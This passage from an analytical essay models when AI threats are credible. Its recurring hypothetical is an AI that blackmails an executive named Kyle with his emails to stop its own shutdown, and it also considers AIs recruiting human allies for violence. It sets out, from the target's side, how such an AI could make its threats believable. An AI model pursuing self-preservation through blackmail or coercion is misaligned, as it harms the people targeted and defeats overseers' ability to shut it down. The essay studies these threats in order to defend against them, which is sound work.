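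Economists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff (Crawford, 1998, *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*). A bluffer's threat becomes cheap talk when *L* is zero. Cheap talk can still help people who want the same thing, such as two drivers agreeing on which side of a lane to take, but here senders that can hurt the target and senders that can't all want him to yield.

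Much of what a chatbot writes is close to this limit. If it keeps no memory between conversations and the user closes the window, it is hard to say what it has lost by making an empty threat. So von Hagen had little reason to think the Bing chatbot would make only threats it could carry out.

The formula for *b*, on the other hand, doesn't contain *L*. If developers began to delete every AI they caught bluffing, the model predicts that AIs would bluff as often as before and targets would give in more often. Any fall in bluffing would make threats more believable, so targets would give in more often and bluffing would become attractive again. But this happens only if targets notice the change and adjust. Someone receiving his first threat from an AI has no earlier threats to compare it with, so harsher penalties would probably reduce bluffing at first.

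### Where the model may fail

The target in this game knows all the quantities, including how often bluffers bluff. He is also certain that a capable AI would carry out its threat and that yielding would keep him safe. If he doubts the AI's willingness, *m* must be the share of AIs that are both able and willing. If he doubts that yielding would keep him safe, yielding is worth less to him and the threshold rises.

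The formula for *b* doesn't apply to a language model that threatens people without comparing payoffs, but the target could still judge a threat by how often such models make them. If half of the incapable systems threaten people whenever someone obstructs them, and one system in ten is capable, about 18 per cent of threats are genuine, so the target should refuse at these stakes.

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that a capable threatener loses no more from a refusal than a bluffer does. A company might fix a chatbot that made an empty threat and keep selling it, but withdraw a model that leaked somebody's secrets. The capable threatener's loss, *K*, would then be larger than the bluffer's loss, *L*. If the target yielded rarely enough to discourage bluffers, he would yield too rarely for a capable AI to risk a threat, leaving only bluffers. So below the threshold no threat would work.

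The game also has other equilibria. If everyone expects the target to dismiss any threat as a bluff, every AI with something to lose stays quiet, and the target never learns whether he was right. This can happen even if nine in ten AIs are capable. However, the target's belief may be hard to justify. If he did receive a threat, he might reason that it more likely came from the kind of AI with less to lose from a refusal, which is the capable kind if *K* is smaller than *L*.

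### What checking is worth

Suppose the target can also inspect his systems before he yields or refuses, and find out whether the AI has what it claims to have. If he thinks the threat has a 0.4 chance of being genuine, he expects to lose 40 whether he yields or refuses without inspecting. If he inspects first, he yields only when the threat is genuine, so he expects to lose 0.4 × 40, or 16. He should therefore be willing to give up as much as 24 for the inspection.

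Checking is worth less to the target when he is already fairly sure whether the threat is real. It is worth 6 at a belief of 0.1, when he would refuse without checking, and 4 at a belief of 0.9, when he would yield without checking. It is worth most at 0.4, the belief he holds given how the bluffers behave.

An inspection that misses some real dangers is still useful. If it never raises a false alarm but misses a fifth of the capable AIs, a clean result lowers his belief that the AI is capable from 0.4 to about 0.12. He can then refuse, and the inspection is worth 19.2, compared with 24 for a perfect one. If he can also remove the danger he finds, for example by closing the account the AI was going to use, he needn't yield, and a perfect inspection is worth the full 40.

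Bluffers also respond to inspections. Suppose the target loses 4 by making a perfect check, can't remove what he finds, and a bluffer who is caught loses *L*. Bluffers now threaten only about once in 81 opportunities, and nine out of ten threats are genuine. A quarter of the time, the target gives in without checking, and otherwise he checks. His average loss per AI falls from 10 to about 4.4. The capable AIs also do better, since he now yields to all of them. An AI that can carry out its threat should therefore welcome a check, unless the check shows the target how to stop it.

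If the AI claims to have Kyle's emails, it can quote two lines from one of them. This proves that it has read the emails, but not that it can send them to anybody. An AI that could easily give such proof and doesn't is probably bluffing. The target may search and discover that an AI has access to his files, but finding nothing doesn't prove that it has no access, especially if he doesn't know where to look.

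The target may also have too little time to check the threat. A two-day inspection is useless when the deadline is seven minutes away, so a bluffer has good reason to set a short deadline. A short deadline is weaker evidence of a bluff if the AI didn't choose it, and Kyle's own company had scheduled the wipe for five o'clock. He might do best to postpone the wipe for an hour, if that satisfies the AI, because postponing is a much smaller concession than giving in and lets him find out what the AI can do. But it also gives a capable AI another hour to prepare.

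Secrecy makes it hard to check whether the AI can carry out its threat. Kyle would have to ask a colleague in the IT department whether the AI could send email outside the company. The colleague would want to know why, and Kyle might end up revealing the affair himself. A company faces a similar problem if the threat concerns something it has hidden from its customers or regulators.

With some threats, the target has no evidence to check in advance. Copying a document leaves the original in place, so without a log there may be no sign that a copy exists. If an AI threatens to give its user subtly bad advice next month, no evidence exists yet, and the target would have to study the AI itself to judge the threat.

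### When calling is too dangerous

A target who can't check a threat can still call the bluff, but if he is wrong, he finds out by suffering the harm. Suppose the harm is 1,000 and he would still lose 40 by yielding. Even a target who is 95 per cent sure that the AI is bluffing should yield, because he expects to lose 50 by refusing.

Bluffing is attractive when the threatened harm is much worse for the target than yielding. If it is 25 times as bad, bluffs can outnumber genuine threats by 24 to 1 before the target starts to refuse. Small demands have the same effect as large harms, so an AI that asks for ten more minutes of operation can succeed with much weaker evidence than one that asks for control of a company's accounts.

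Average losses are also a poor guide for anyone who couldn't survive the bad outcome. A firm that would go bankrupt if the threat proved genuine can't make up the loss over its next hundred threats, as a large insurer might. And if the harm would fall on others, such as a hospital's patients, the person deciding may not feel entitled to take the risk. These considerations apply only if there is some positive reason, beyond the size of the harm it threatens, to think that the AI has the means.

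### Do people ignore empty threats?

In theory, people should ignore threats that the sender would be foolish to carry out. Experimenters have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, the proposer gets nothing and the responder gets nothing or a small fallback payment. A responder who cares only about money should accept anything above the fallback, so his threat to reject a low offer is empty.

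Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003), in *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, had people play a bargaining game in which each side had private information. They could lie about it, and the other side could later discover the lie and punish it. Both lies and empty threats changed what people offered and accepted, in the short and long term. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019), in *Threats*, report from the same experiment that responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher ones. These responders also rejected low offers more often than others did, so their threats helped predict their behaviour, although in theory such talk carries no information.

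In an earlier experiment, *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (2000), the same three researchers, Boles, Croson and Murnighan, paired 220 business students for four rounds of bargaining through networked computers. Proposers divided $27, $47, $25 and $13 in turn, and responders who rejected an offer received a fallback payment of between $1 and $5. Before each offer, the responder could send a message containing a threat, a demand or a claim about the fallback payment. Some responders didn't know how much money the proposer had, and some of these learned the true amounts after the second round.

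People lied mostly when the other side couldn't check. The researchers scored each message from 0 for no deception to 2 for an outright lie. Proposers averaged 0.07 when the responder knew how much money there was. They averaged 0.33 or 0.43 when the responder didn't, depending on whether the experimenters later revealed the amount. Responders who knew the amount also made stronger threats, presumably because they could tell when an offer was low.

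After the second round, responders who had just learned of a lie accepted 36 per cent of the liar's next offers, while those who never learned that their partner had lied accepted 79 per cent. The exposed liars' offers weren't smaller, so the responders seem to have been punishing the liars. Doing so cost the responders money. They earned an average of $6.45 in that round, compared with $11.05 for those who remained deceived. This is evidence that exposure hurts a bluffer even when the other side loses by punishing the bluff, but it comes from only 11 exposed liars and 14 unexposed ones. The lies were also about how much money there was, which is closer to a false claim of capability than to an unkept threat.

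People who make threats may also become more willing to carry them out. Tingley and Walter ran laboratory games in which one player defends a position against possible entrants. They found that costless threats deterred entrants in the early periods of play, and that defenders became more eager to fight after making them. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith attribute this kind of behaviour to anger. In one of their games, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab, which gives her $17 and him $3. If she grabs, he can accept the $3 or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated and takes the money. If he threatened her and expected her to give way, he is $10 worse off than he expected, and he may give up the $3 to punish her.

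The 2019 draft describes an experiment at Virginia Tech with 294 participants, in which half the sessions allowed messages. The threats changed what people expected, deterred many first players from grabbing, and led to more punishment when they failed to deter. A later version, *Credible Threats* (2025), considers whether a threat could backfire by angering its recipient. In its model, a threatener who already expects defiance isn't frustrated when it comes, so he doesn't punish it, and he has no way to make the other player worse off for defying him.

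Some of the evidence that people carry out threats is limited. Dufwenberg and colleagues discuss a 2004 experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which participants made only nine threats. The participants had the chance to carry out five of these but carried out only one. Dufwenberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which threats made people contribute more to a shared fund, but the effect weakened as the game was repeated.

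The people making threats in these experiments could all certainly carry them out, since rejecting an offer takes one click. The experiments support the view that people respond to words that cost nothing to send, but they don't show how people judge whether a stranger is able to carry out a threat. The explanation from anger also may not apply to AI, since a target has little reason to think that a refusal would make a language model act against its own interests, as disappointment makes the second player above do.

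### Trading on somebody else's name

A bluffer can succeed by persuading the target that it belongs to a group he already fears, without having to persuade him that it is dangerous itself. *Payment, Protection and Punishment* (Smith and Varese, 2001) analyses criminals who pretend to belong to the Mafia. Real Mafiosi and "fakers" both demand money from shopkeepers and other business owners, who can't easily tell them apart. In the basic version of the model, only real Mafiosi punish a refusal, and only when few police are about. A faker who took revenge would risk attracting both the police and the Mafia.

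*The Extortion Relationship* (2016), which builds a computer simulation on this model, describes three outcomes. If the police are usually present in force, owners never pay, and fakers don't bother asking. If police are scarce and most people who demand money are real Mafiosi, owners pay every demand, and the fakers profit from the Mafia's name. In between, fakers sometimes demand money and owners sometimes refuse. This case closely resembles the game with bluffers when *m* is below *C*/*H*.

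The repeated version of the model is less stable. Smith and Varese explain that owners who suspect fakers refuse some demands to filter them out. Some of the refused demands come from real Mafiosi, who punish the owners to restore their own reputation. Owners become afraid again, fakers return, and the cycle repeats. Changes in policing, quarrels over who leads the Mafia, and inflation can also set off violence until people's beliefs settle. Violence in this model is therefore a sign that the Mafia's control is incomplete, because if everyone believed its threats, it would have nobody to punish.

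The simulation also lets owners gradually forget punishment. An owner pays if his estimate of the chance of punishment, multiplied by the damage, is at least the sum demanded, which is the same rule as *m* × *H* ≥ *C*. After being punished, he thinks another refusal is certain to bring punishment, then divides his estimate by 1.1 at every step without punishment. The demand is 100 and the damage 1,000,000, so he keeps paying until his estimate drops below one in 10,000. That takes 97 steps, or a little over three months of simulated time, during which a faker could collect from him just as easily as a Mafioso. In an extended version, owners also learn from what happens to their neighbours, and the Mafia needs far less punishment to keep them paying.

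A well-publicised attack by an AI could have the same effect on people who had never dealt with that AI. A weaker model, or a person with an email account, could then claim to be the AI in the news. If the story raised the target's estimate of *m* from 0.1 to 0.2, there would be room for twice as many bluffs.

The comparison with the Mafia fails because an AI may be unable to protect its name. Varese told the NZ Herald that a powerful criminal brand reduces the need for violence, because people already know that its owner is serious. The Mafia can defend its brand by hunting down fakers. It isn't clear how an AI would stop others from using its name, and its developer would hardly want to make its threats more believable. An anonymous impostor may therefore have very little to lose. In the model, targets should almost never give in to threats made in the AI's name while *m* is below the threshold.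 But once fear of the name raises *m* above the threshold, they give in to every impostor whose demand is small enough.

### Refusing everyone

A target can try to avoid threats by announcing that he will never yield. If the AIs believe him, a bluffer expects to lose *L* by threatening and a capable AI expects to lose *K*, so neither has a reason to threaten. In the example with ten capable AIs out of 100, his average loss falls from 10 to zero.

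Refusing every threat is less risky than it sounds when few AIs can carry one out. In the worst case, all ten capable AIs go ahead anyway and each inflicts a harm of 100, for an average loss of 10 across all the AIs, capable or not. The target was already losing that much to the mix of genuine threats and bluffs. But if he could have checked threats easily, he would have lost only about 4.4, and refusing them all could leave him worse off.

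The policy of refusing is also a gamble when *m* is above the threshold. Suppose six AIs in ten are capable. Without the policy, they all threaten him and he loses 40 to each. With it, he loses nothing if it deters them all, and an average of 60 per AI if it deters none of the capable ones. He does better by refusing as long as fewer than two-thirds of the capable AIs threaten him anyway.

The company doesn't have to follow the policy perfectly. With *V* at 30 and *K* at 5, a capable AI gains by threatening only if the target yields more than one time in seven, so a company that gave in to one threat in ten would still deter it, along with every bluffer. But if *K* is only 1, the company can give in to no more than one threat in 31, and if *K* is zero, any chance that it will give in makes the threat worthwhile. Refusal therefore gives the least protection against a capable AI in the position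 of Kyle's.

A policy of refusing every threat is hard to keep for the same reason that a threat is hard to carry out. Refusing is a good plan before any threat arrives, but once an AI has proved that it holds damaging emails, yielding may be the smaller loss. An AI that understands this may not believe a company that announces such a policy. The company may also be determined to ignore threats when the AI's builder has set it to act whatever the company says. The company then refuses, the AI carries out its threat, and the target suffers the harm.

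Anger may help the target resist. The responders in the 2000 experiment gave up money to punish people who had lied to them, and people who feel insulted by a threat may refuse it even when yielding would leave them better off. Fear could just as easily make them yield, and a company can't rely on its executives being angry rather than frightened.

A company's policy of refusing threats also leaves individuals to suffer the consequences. If Kyle refuses, he may lose his marriage, while his employer loses very little. If he cancels the wipe and invents a technical reason, his employer may never find out. The policy will fail without the company's knowledge if it punishes executives for having secrets, because they then have a second reason to hide the threat. The policy would be more likely to work if Kyle could report the email without losing his job, and if someone the AI had no compromising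 information about then decided whether to go ahead with the shutdown.

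## What happened when people sent empty threats over the internet?

People who send anonymous threats by email are in much the same position as a chatbot that can't carry out its threats. The target can't see the sender, the message costs almost nothing to send, and a sender who stays hidden loses little if the target refuses. Some of these senders have collected a lot of money, although the game with bluffers predicts that such threats will rarely work unless many of the senders can carry them out.

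The comparison with AI is limited because an anonymous human could be nearby. Someone who reads that a stranger will throw acid at him can imagine the stranger waiting outside, which makes less sense if he knows the sender is software. The comparison works better for harms that can be inflicted remotely, such as publishing a video or taking a website offline. Another difference is that anonymous criminals usually want money, which any target can send, whereas Kyle's AI wanted a particular person to cancel a particular shutdown.

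### The Armada Collective

In March 2016, businesses began receiving emails signed "Armada Collective". The senders threatened a DDoS attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic, unless the business paid in Bitcoin by a certain date. Prince (2016) reports in *Empty DDoS Threats* that they asked for between 10 and 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000, whatever the size of the business. More than 100 current and prospective customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from such attacks, said they had received the emails. Nearly all the recipients Cloudflare knew of refused to pay, and neither Cloudflare nor the other protection companies it asked could find one that the group had then attacked.

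The senders had no way to reward anyone for paying, because they couldn't tell who had paid. They gave several businesses the same Bitcoin address and asked them for the same amount at the same time, and the payments carried no names. Their email claimed that they would know who had paid. So *q* and *r* were equal, and a business would have gained nothing by paying even if the senders had been able to attack. A target could discover this only by comparing his email with someone else's or searching for the address online.

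Some businesses paid. An analyst at Chainalysis, a firm that traces Bitcoin payments, concluded that victims had sent the group more than $100,000. Prince also gives a higher figure, "hundreds of thousands of dollars", but cites no source for it. At the group's asking prices, between five and 22 payments would add up to $100,000.

The group's name probably explains much of its success. An earlier Armada Collective had attacked businesses that refused to pay. It may have been the same gang as DD4BC, which carried out 141 attacks between September 2014 and August 2015, according to SecurityWeek's *Empty DDoS Threats*. The original group usually launched a small attack before demanding payment, to prove its ability. It went quiet in November 2015, and police arrested suspected members of DD4BC two months later. The new emails encouraged recipients to look up the name on Google, where they would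 find the original group's record. The senders were using another group's reputation, as fakers do when they claim to be the Mafia.

This advice backfired when Cloudflare's article exposing the group became the first search result. The Armada emails stopped within days, but the senders could easily change their name, and Cloudflare's customers began to hear from a "Lizard Squad", also the name of a well-known hacking group. Paine reports in *Lizard Squad Ransom Threats* that at least 500 identical emails went out with the same payment address, and that Cloudflare again saw no attacks.

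### Was every threat empty?

Two articles on the news site Softpedia cast some doubt on Cloudflare's account. In April 2016, Softpedia reported that two VPN services, BlackVPN and Cloak VPN, had suffered DDoS attacks after receiving threats. BlackVPN's threat used the Armada name, but Cloak had never said that its threat came from the group. Softpedia suggested that there might be more than one copycat. In September, Softpedia reported that its own site had been under attack for at least 12 hours when it published an article about the group.

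Softpedia was in a good position to know that its site was under attack, but it offers no evidence of who was responsible. The security writer Graham Cluley's site was also attacked after he covered the original group. In *I wrote about DDoS attacks, and my website got DDoS attacked*, he says that he can't confirm who did it and that he never received a demand. Even if the copycats did attack Softpedia, they were punishing bad publicity, so the attack would show that they had the means, but not that they would attack a business that refused to pay.

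The attacks on the VPN services are stronger evidence, because both had received threats. They show that a business couldn't safely dismiss an email just because it used the Armada name, though they don't show that Cloudflare was wrong about the emails it had seen. Prince himself warns that other groups active at the time were carrying out their threats.

People kept sending threats under the name "Armada Collective". In September 2016, a bookkeeper in South Africa received a demand for one bitcoin, then about $610. He refused, and no attack followed. In July 2017, a company received another such email and the short test attack it promised. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *DDoS Extortion E-mail*, the traffic didn't come from the powerful network of hijacked computers that the senders claimed to control, and the centre knew of no case in which a full attack had followed such an email.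 The test showed only that the senders could launch an attack much smaller than the one they threatened.

### Webcam footage that didn't exist

Since 2018, other senders have emailed millions of people, claiming to have filmed them through their webcams while they watched pornography. The senders threaten to share the video with the recipient's contacts unless he pays in Bitcoin. To make the claim more believable, many include a password that the recipient has really used. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) found about half of a sample of these passwords in old data leaks that anyone could obtain. A sender can quote a password from such a leak without ever having had access to the recipient's webcam.

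The researchers studied 4.3 million of these emails, which a spam filter had caught, and extracted 12,533 Bitcoin addresses from them. Only 245 of the addresses had received any money. They used public Bitcoin transaction records to find other addresses that the same people probably controlled, then excluded payments that didn't match the amounts demanded and transfers between the senders' own addresses. That left about 2,300 payments from June 2018 to April 2019, worth between $1.30 million and $1.35 million in total, an average of about $577 each.

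Paquet-Clouston and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, because they probably saw only part of a larger campaign. They also acknowledge that some payments may have come from other frauds. A single person or group probably controlled most of the money.

People were still sending these emails in 2026. In March, Spain's national cybersecurity institute warned of a mass campaign that threatened to release intimate videos unless recipients paid between $750 and $950 within about two days, according to RTVE's *Alerta por correos de sextorsión que amenazan con difundir vídeos íntimos* (2026). The institute said that senders who had such a video would include proof. In Japan, a government-backed advice line received 19 enquiries about these emails between July and September, and none of the callers was known to have paid, according to FORSMILE's *【「ビットコインで払え」と脅すメールが届いたら】払わず、返信せず、削除する* (2026).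 That is weak evidence that nobody pays, because people who ask for advice are less likely to pay than people who tell no one.

### A bomb and a ransom letter

On 13 December 2018, organisations across the United States and Canada received emails claiming a bomb was in their building. The senders demanded about $20,000 and said, according to SC Magazine, that a "recruited mercenary" had planted the bomb. The senders may have been on another continent, but inventing an accomplice let them threaten physical harm.

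The emailed bomb threats led to the evacuation of schools, newspapers and transport systems, according to Cisco, but hardly anyone sent money. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found 17 Bitcoin addresses in the emails. Two had received a payment, each of less than a dollar. People were worried enough to leave their buildings, but leaving protected them better than paying a stranger would have. They could also call the police to search for a bomb.

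Some of the computers that sent the bomb threats had also sent fake webcam threats. By the next day, the senders had switched to threatening individuals with acid, and those emails hadn't earned anything either when Talos published its findings. But Talos counted after only about a day, and the webcam emails averaged seven payments a day at a much lower price, so a day without a real payment is weaker evidence of failure than it seems.

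The largest demands came by post. In early 2025, American executives, mostly in health care, began to receive letters claiming that BianLian had stolen their company's data. BianLian is a real criminal group that breaks into companies' systems and threatens to publish what it finds. The letters demanded between $250,000 and $500,000 within ten days, according to the FBI's *Mail Scam Targeting Corporate Executives Claims Ties to Ransomware* (2025). The FBI found no connection between the senders and the group.

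GuidePoint Security's *Snail Mail Fail* (2025) reproduces one of the letters, in which the senders try to establish all three beliefs that a threat needs. As evidence that they are able and willing to publish a company's data, they link to BianLian's real website, where the group publishes data from companies that refused to pay. For assurance, they write that "our industry only works if we hold up our end of the bargain". But anyone who knew the website's address could have copied it into a letter, and GuidePoint found no sign of a break-in at the companies whose letters it examined.

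BianLian was a useful name for the impostors to borrow because victims often paid the real group. Arete (2025), a company that helps victims of cyberattacks, reports that victims paid in 52 per cent of the BianLian cases it handled in 2024, compared with 29 per cent across all groups. We don't know whether anyone paid the impostors. The Stack noted that the FBI's warning didn't give the number of recipients or mention any payments.

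| Campaign | Typical demand | Known takings |
|---|---|---|
| "Armada Collective", 2016 | $4,600–$23,000 | more than $100,000 |
| Webcam emails, 2018–19 | $249 (Spanish) to $745 (English) on average | $1.30–1.35 million in 11 months |
| Bomb emails, 2018 | about $20,000 | less than $2 after about a day |
| "BianLian" letters, 2025 | $250,000–$500,000 | unknown |

### Why did some bluffs earn money?

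The webcam senders demanded the least money and earned the most. A small ransom is cheaper to pay and less worth checking, since a recipient might have to pay an expert more than the ransom to examine his computer. A company that receives a demand for $350,000 has good reason to investigate first. But a low price isn't enough to get people to pay. The bookkeeper's $610 demand listed a payment address that had appeared in similar emails since the start of the year, and Softpedia found that nobody had ever paid into it.

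It also matters whether the target can disprove the threat. Police can search a building for a bomb, and a company can look for signs of a break-in, although it may miss them. It is much harder to prove that a stranger has no video of you, unless you have no webcam or have never done what the email describes. A business threatened with a DDoS attack can't inspect the attacker's equipment, so it may have to wait for the deadline to find out whether the threat is real. Both campaigns known to have made money used threats that were hard to disprove.

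Shame can stop someone who receives a webcam email from showing it to a friend who might recognise the fraud, just as it might stop Kyle from asking his IT department for help. Someone who receives a bomb threat has no such reason to keep quiet. The senders of the Armada emails and the BianLian letters tried to isolate their targets in other ways, the first by promising that nobody would ever know the business had cooperated, and the second by telling executives not to go to the police.

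A well-known name helps when few people could carry out the threat, as with a large DDoS attack. The webcam senders didn't need one, because people can easily believe that an unknown hacker has got into their computer. A name also gives the target something to look up, which worked for the Armada copycats until Cloudflare exposed them.

These explanations are plausible, but four campaigns can't show how much each factor matters. The bomb emails differed from the webcam emails in price, type of harm and type of target. The webcam senders don't seem to have known what worked either. They reused payment addresses across different versions of the email, so they couldn't tell which version persuaded people, and they didn't demand more from recipients whose passwords they had.

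### How many targets paid?

The amount that a campaign earns depends on the number of messages, the share of them that lead to a payment, and the average payment:

**takings = messages × share that lead to payment × average payment**

A large total can therefore come from a tiny share of recipients. The share who paid after the webcam threats is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the emails reached people. The spam filter stopped all 4.3 million emails in the study, so the 2,300 payments must have come from people who received others. Dividing the payments by the emails in the study gives about one in 1,900, which is therefore not the share that paid.

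A rough calculation suggests that very few recipients paid. To estimate the senders' costs, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues assumed that the senders rented a network that could send 100 million emails a month for $10,000. If the senders used its full capacity for 11 months, they sent 1.1 billion emails, and about one in 480,000 led to a payment. The share of recipients who paid would be higher, because many received the email repeatedly. In a sample of webcam emails from 2018, Cisco Talos found an average of almost 15 per recipient. At that rate, about one recipient in 32,000 would have paid.

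The senders could have made a profit with far fewer payments. Eighteen payments of $577 would have covered the $10,000 rent, so they needed only one payment for every 5.6 million emails.

The BianLian impostors could also have succeeded with only a small share of recipients paying, in their case because each payment would have been large. If one executive in a thousand had paid $250,000, each letter would have earned $250 on average, far more than the cost of a stamp. The letters could therefore have made money even if posting them to companies one by one was inefficient, as a security expert quoted by CyberScoop said. A single $250,000 payment would also have been more than twice what Chainalysis traced to the Armada copycats.

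National crime figures don't show the share either. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025 (IC3, 2026), and losses from extortion came to $122.5 million (CyberScoop, 2026). These totals include both empty threats and threats the sender could carry out, and they leave out everyone who deleted the message or paid without telling anyone.

An AI that could send millions of messages and accept money from anyone might therefore profit from threats that almost nobody believed. But a bluffing AI that needs one particular person to cancel a shutdown can't make up for disbelief by writing to more people. If that person were as likely to give in as the webcam recipients in the rough calculation, the threat would have about a 1 in 32,000 chance of working.

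## Can an AI threaten through human allies?

The senders of the 2018 bomb emails invented a mercenary so they could threaten physical harm. An AI could also invent an accomplice, or it could have a real one. If Kyle's AI threatened to have his house burned down, he would have to judge a person he had never met and probably knew about only from the AI.

### Five things the target must believe

A threat that depends on a human ally works best if the target believes that:

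1. the ally exists;
2. the ally can find him and get to him;
3. the ally is prepared to obey an order to hurt him;
4. after a refusal, the AI will give the order and the ally will carry it out;
5. the ally will leave him alone if he yields.

Suppose he gives each of these statements a 0.7 chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The first four chances multiply to 0.24, which is *q*, the chance of harm after refusing. If he yields, an ally who would have punished a refusal still has a 0.3 chance of attacking him, so *r* is 0.07. The difference between *q* and *r* is 0.17, which is also the product of all five chances. With the earlier harm of 100, yielding reduces his expected harm by 17, but he loses 20 by yielding, so he refuses, although he thinks each statement is more likely true than false. At 0.8 each, the difference would be 0.33 and he would yield.

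If he judged each statement without assuming the others were true, he can't simply multiply their probabilities. He might think the AI is equally likely to be working with an organised gang or to have only exchanged messages with a few strangers. Each statement has a 0.95 chance of being true in the first case and a 0.45 chance in the second. The overall chance of each is still 0.7, but the difference between *q* and *r* is now 0.40, so he yields. A single piece of evidence can also support several statements. A recent photograph of his front door would suggest that an ally exists, can reach him, and follows at least small orders.

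An AI might claim to have many allies, so that it matters less if one of them backs out. The table assumes that the allies act independently, that each has the chances above, and that one attack does all the harm.

| Allies | *q* | *r* | *q* − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

A few more allies make the threat stronger, because only one of them has to act if the target refuses. But if the target yields, all of them have to hold back, and with 20 allies the target can hardly be sure that they will.

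### What remote recruits have done

On 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that British investigators found the three did not know they were working for Russia. Their video of the fire went to Dylan Earl, a young man in contact with the Russian paramilitary organisation Wagner through Telegram.

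The London fire is one of 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 that the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank GLOBSEC have linked to Russia, which denies such accusations. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports that about 95 per cent of the 172 known perpetrators had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. So people who give orders from another country can get strangers to commit arson. But these were attacks and plots, and most provide little evidence about whether an ally would hold off if a target gave in.

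The failure rate of such plots is hard to estimate. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that of 110 incidents up to July 2025, 89 succeeded and 21 were foiled, a failure rate of about one in five. The number of disrupted plots could be much higher, according to the study behind these figures, because intelligence services keep some of them secret. European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*, which would put the failure rate above half. Even that rate leaves out recruits who accepted a job and never turned up.

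Most attempts to recruit people probably fail. UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp, and Discord* (2026) reports a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that Russian services have posted more than 20 million disguised job adverts since the start of 2026. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the number is hard to check, but even a hundredth of it would far exceed the 151 known incidents. A sabotage campaign can still succeed if any recruit sets fire to something, but an AI that has threatened Kyle needs someone who can get to him.

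Criminal gangs use remote recruits against particular people. Europol, the EU's police agency, calls this "violence-as-a-service", and its taskforce, GRIMM, began work in April 2025. In the first six months, police arrested 63 people for carrying out or planning violence, 40 for helping them, 84 for recruiting and only six for ordering it, according to Slashdot's *193 Cybercrims Arrested, Accused of Plotting 'Violence-As-a-Service'*. By June 2026 there had been nearly 300 arrests, and investigators had linked more than 1,500 people to these crimes, according to ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026). These figures don't show a recruit's chance of arrest, because nobody knows how many jobs the police never heard about. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT notes that the authorities there rarely identify the perpetrators.

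People who order violence seem to run less risk than those who carry it out, though distance doesn't always protect them. In August and September 2026, police in Spain, Morocco and France arrested five people suspected of organising violence for hire or recruiting people to carry it out, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco*. An AI can't go to prison, but its developer can shut it down, and its recruits can still be arrested.

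Russia now relies less on strangers. In 2023 it mainly used one-time agents recruited online, according to Poland's internal security service, but in 2024 and 2025 it put more effort into sabotage cells drawn from organised crime and preferred people with military or police experience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026) also reports that Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in those two years, as many as in the previous three decades. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) found that more than a third of 145 low-level agents had taken part in several operations. If a state with money and trained officers prefers people it has used before, the target of an AI's threat has reason to doubt that a newly recruited stranger would carry it out.

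### Believers

Some people might help an AI because they think it deserves to survive or that its cause is just. Others might join because they expect it to win, an expectation that depends on the AI's claims about its future power. A believer doesn't need to be paid and can act after the AI is gone, which would help an AI facing deletion, as Kyle's AI was.

A human ally may also be more willing to punish than the AI is. A believer who is furious with Kyle may want to hurt him regardless of the consequences, which makes the AI's threat more credible if Kyle knows that such a person exists.

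But someone who wants to punish Kyle may do it even if Kyle gives in. Suppose that, because the ally is eager, Kyle raises his estimates for the third and fourth statements to 0.95 and lowers the fifth to 0.3. Kyle is then in much more danger, because *q* rises from 0.24 to 0.44, but he has less reason to comply, because the difference between *q* and *r* falls from 0.17 to 0.13.

Earl, who led the London arson, shows how hard it can be to control a willing ally. ICCT counts his group among the believers and says that they approached Russian intelligence themselves, although Sahuquillo writes that Wagner contacted him. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that his handlers reduced his £9,000 fee because he burned the warehouse without waiting for their final confirmation. Acting too soon would be a much worse mistake when the aim is to threaten, because an ally who attacks before the deadline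 gives the target no chance to yield.

Pure believers are also rare in this evidence. ICCT found clear pro-Kremlin views in 26 of the 172 perpetrators. All but one of these knew whom they were working for, but most were still willing to take money. A believer may drop out if he learns that the AI lied to him, or go to the police when it asks for violence. He may also add demands of his own, and then the AI can't promise the target that meeting the AI's demand will be enough.

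### People who are paid

Money was the most important motive in ICCT's cases, and the sums were often small. Most people who travelled abroad to carry out an attack received only a few hundred euros. Ukrainian military intelligence puts the usual reward at $1,500 to $3,000, paid once someone confirms the result.

Paying afterwards gives the recruit a reason to do the job, but he has to trust whoever is paying. NDTV describes an 18-year-old in Stockholm who agreed to kill a man for money, shot a 20-year-old student by mistake, and went to prison for life without being paid. Russian handlers usually abandon their recruits after an operation, according to Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, cited in UA.News' *Russia is recruiting Ukrainian refugees to carry out sabotage operations* (2026). A recruit who knows this may ask for the money first, but then he can keep it and do nothing. An AI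 facing deletion can't pay anyone after it is deleted, so somebody else would have to hold the money.

A paid ally can also bargain for himself. If he expects $3,000 for causing $10,000 of damage, he and the target would both do better if the target paid him $5,000 not to do it. The target, who doesn't know who the ally is, can't propose this. The ally can, but he would have to reveal himself, and the target might call the police. Or the ally could take the target's money and then cause the damage anyway.

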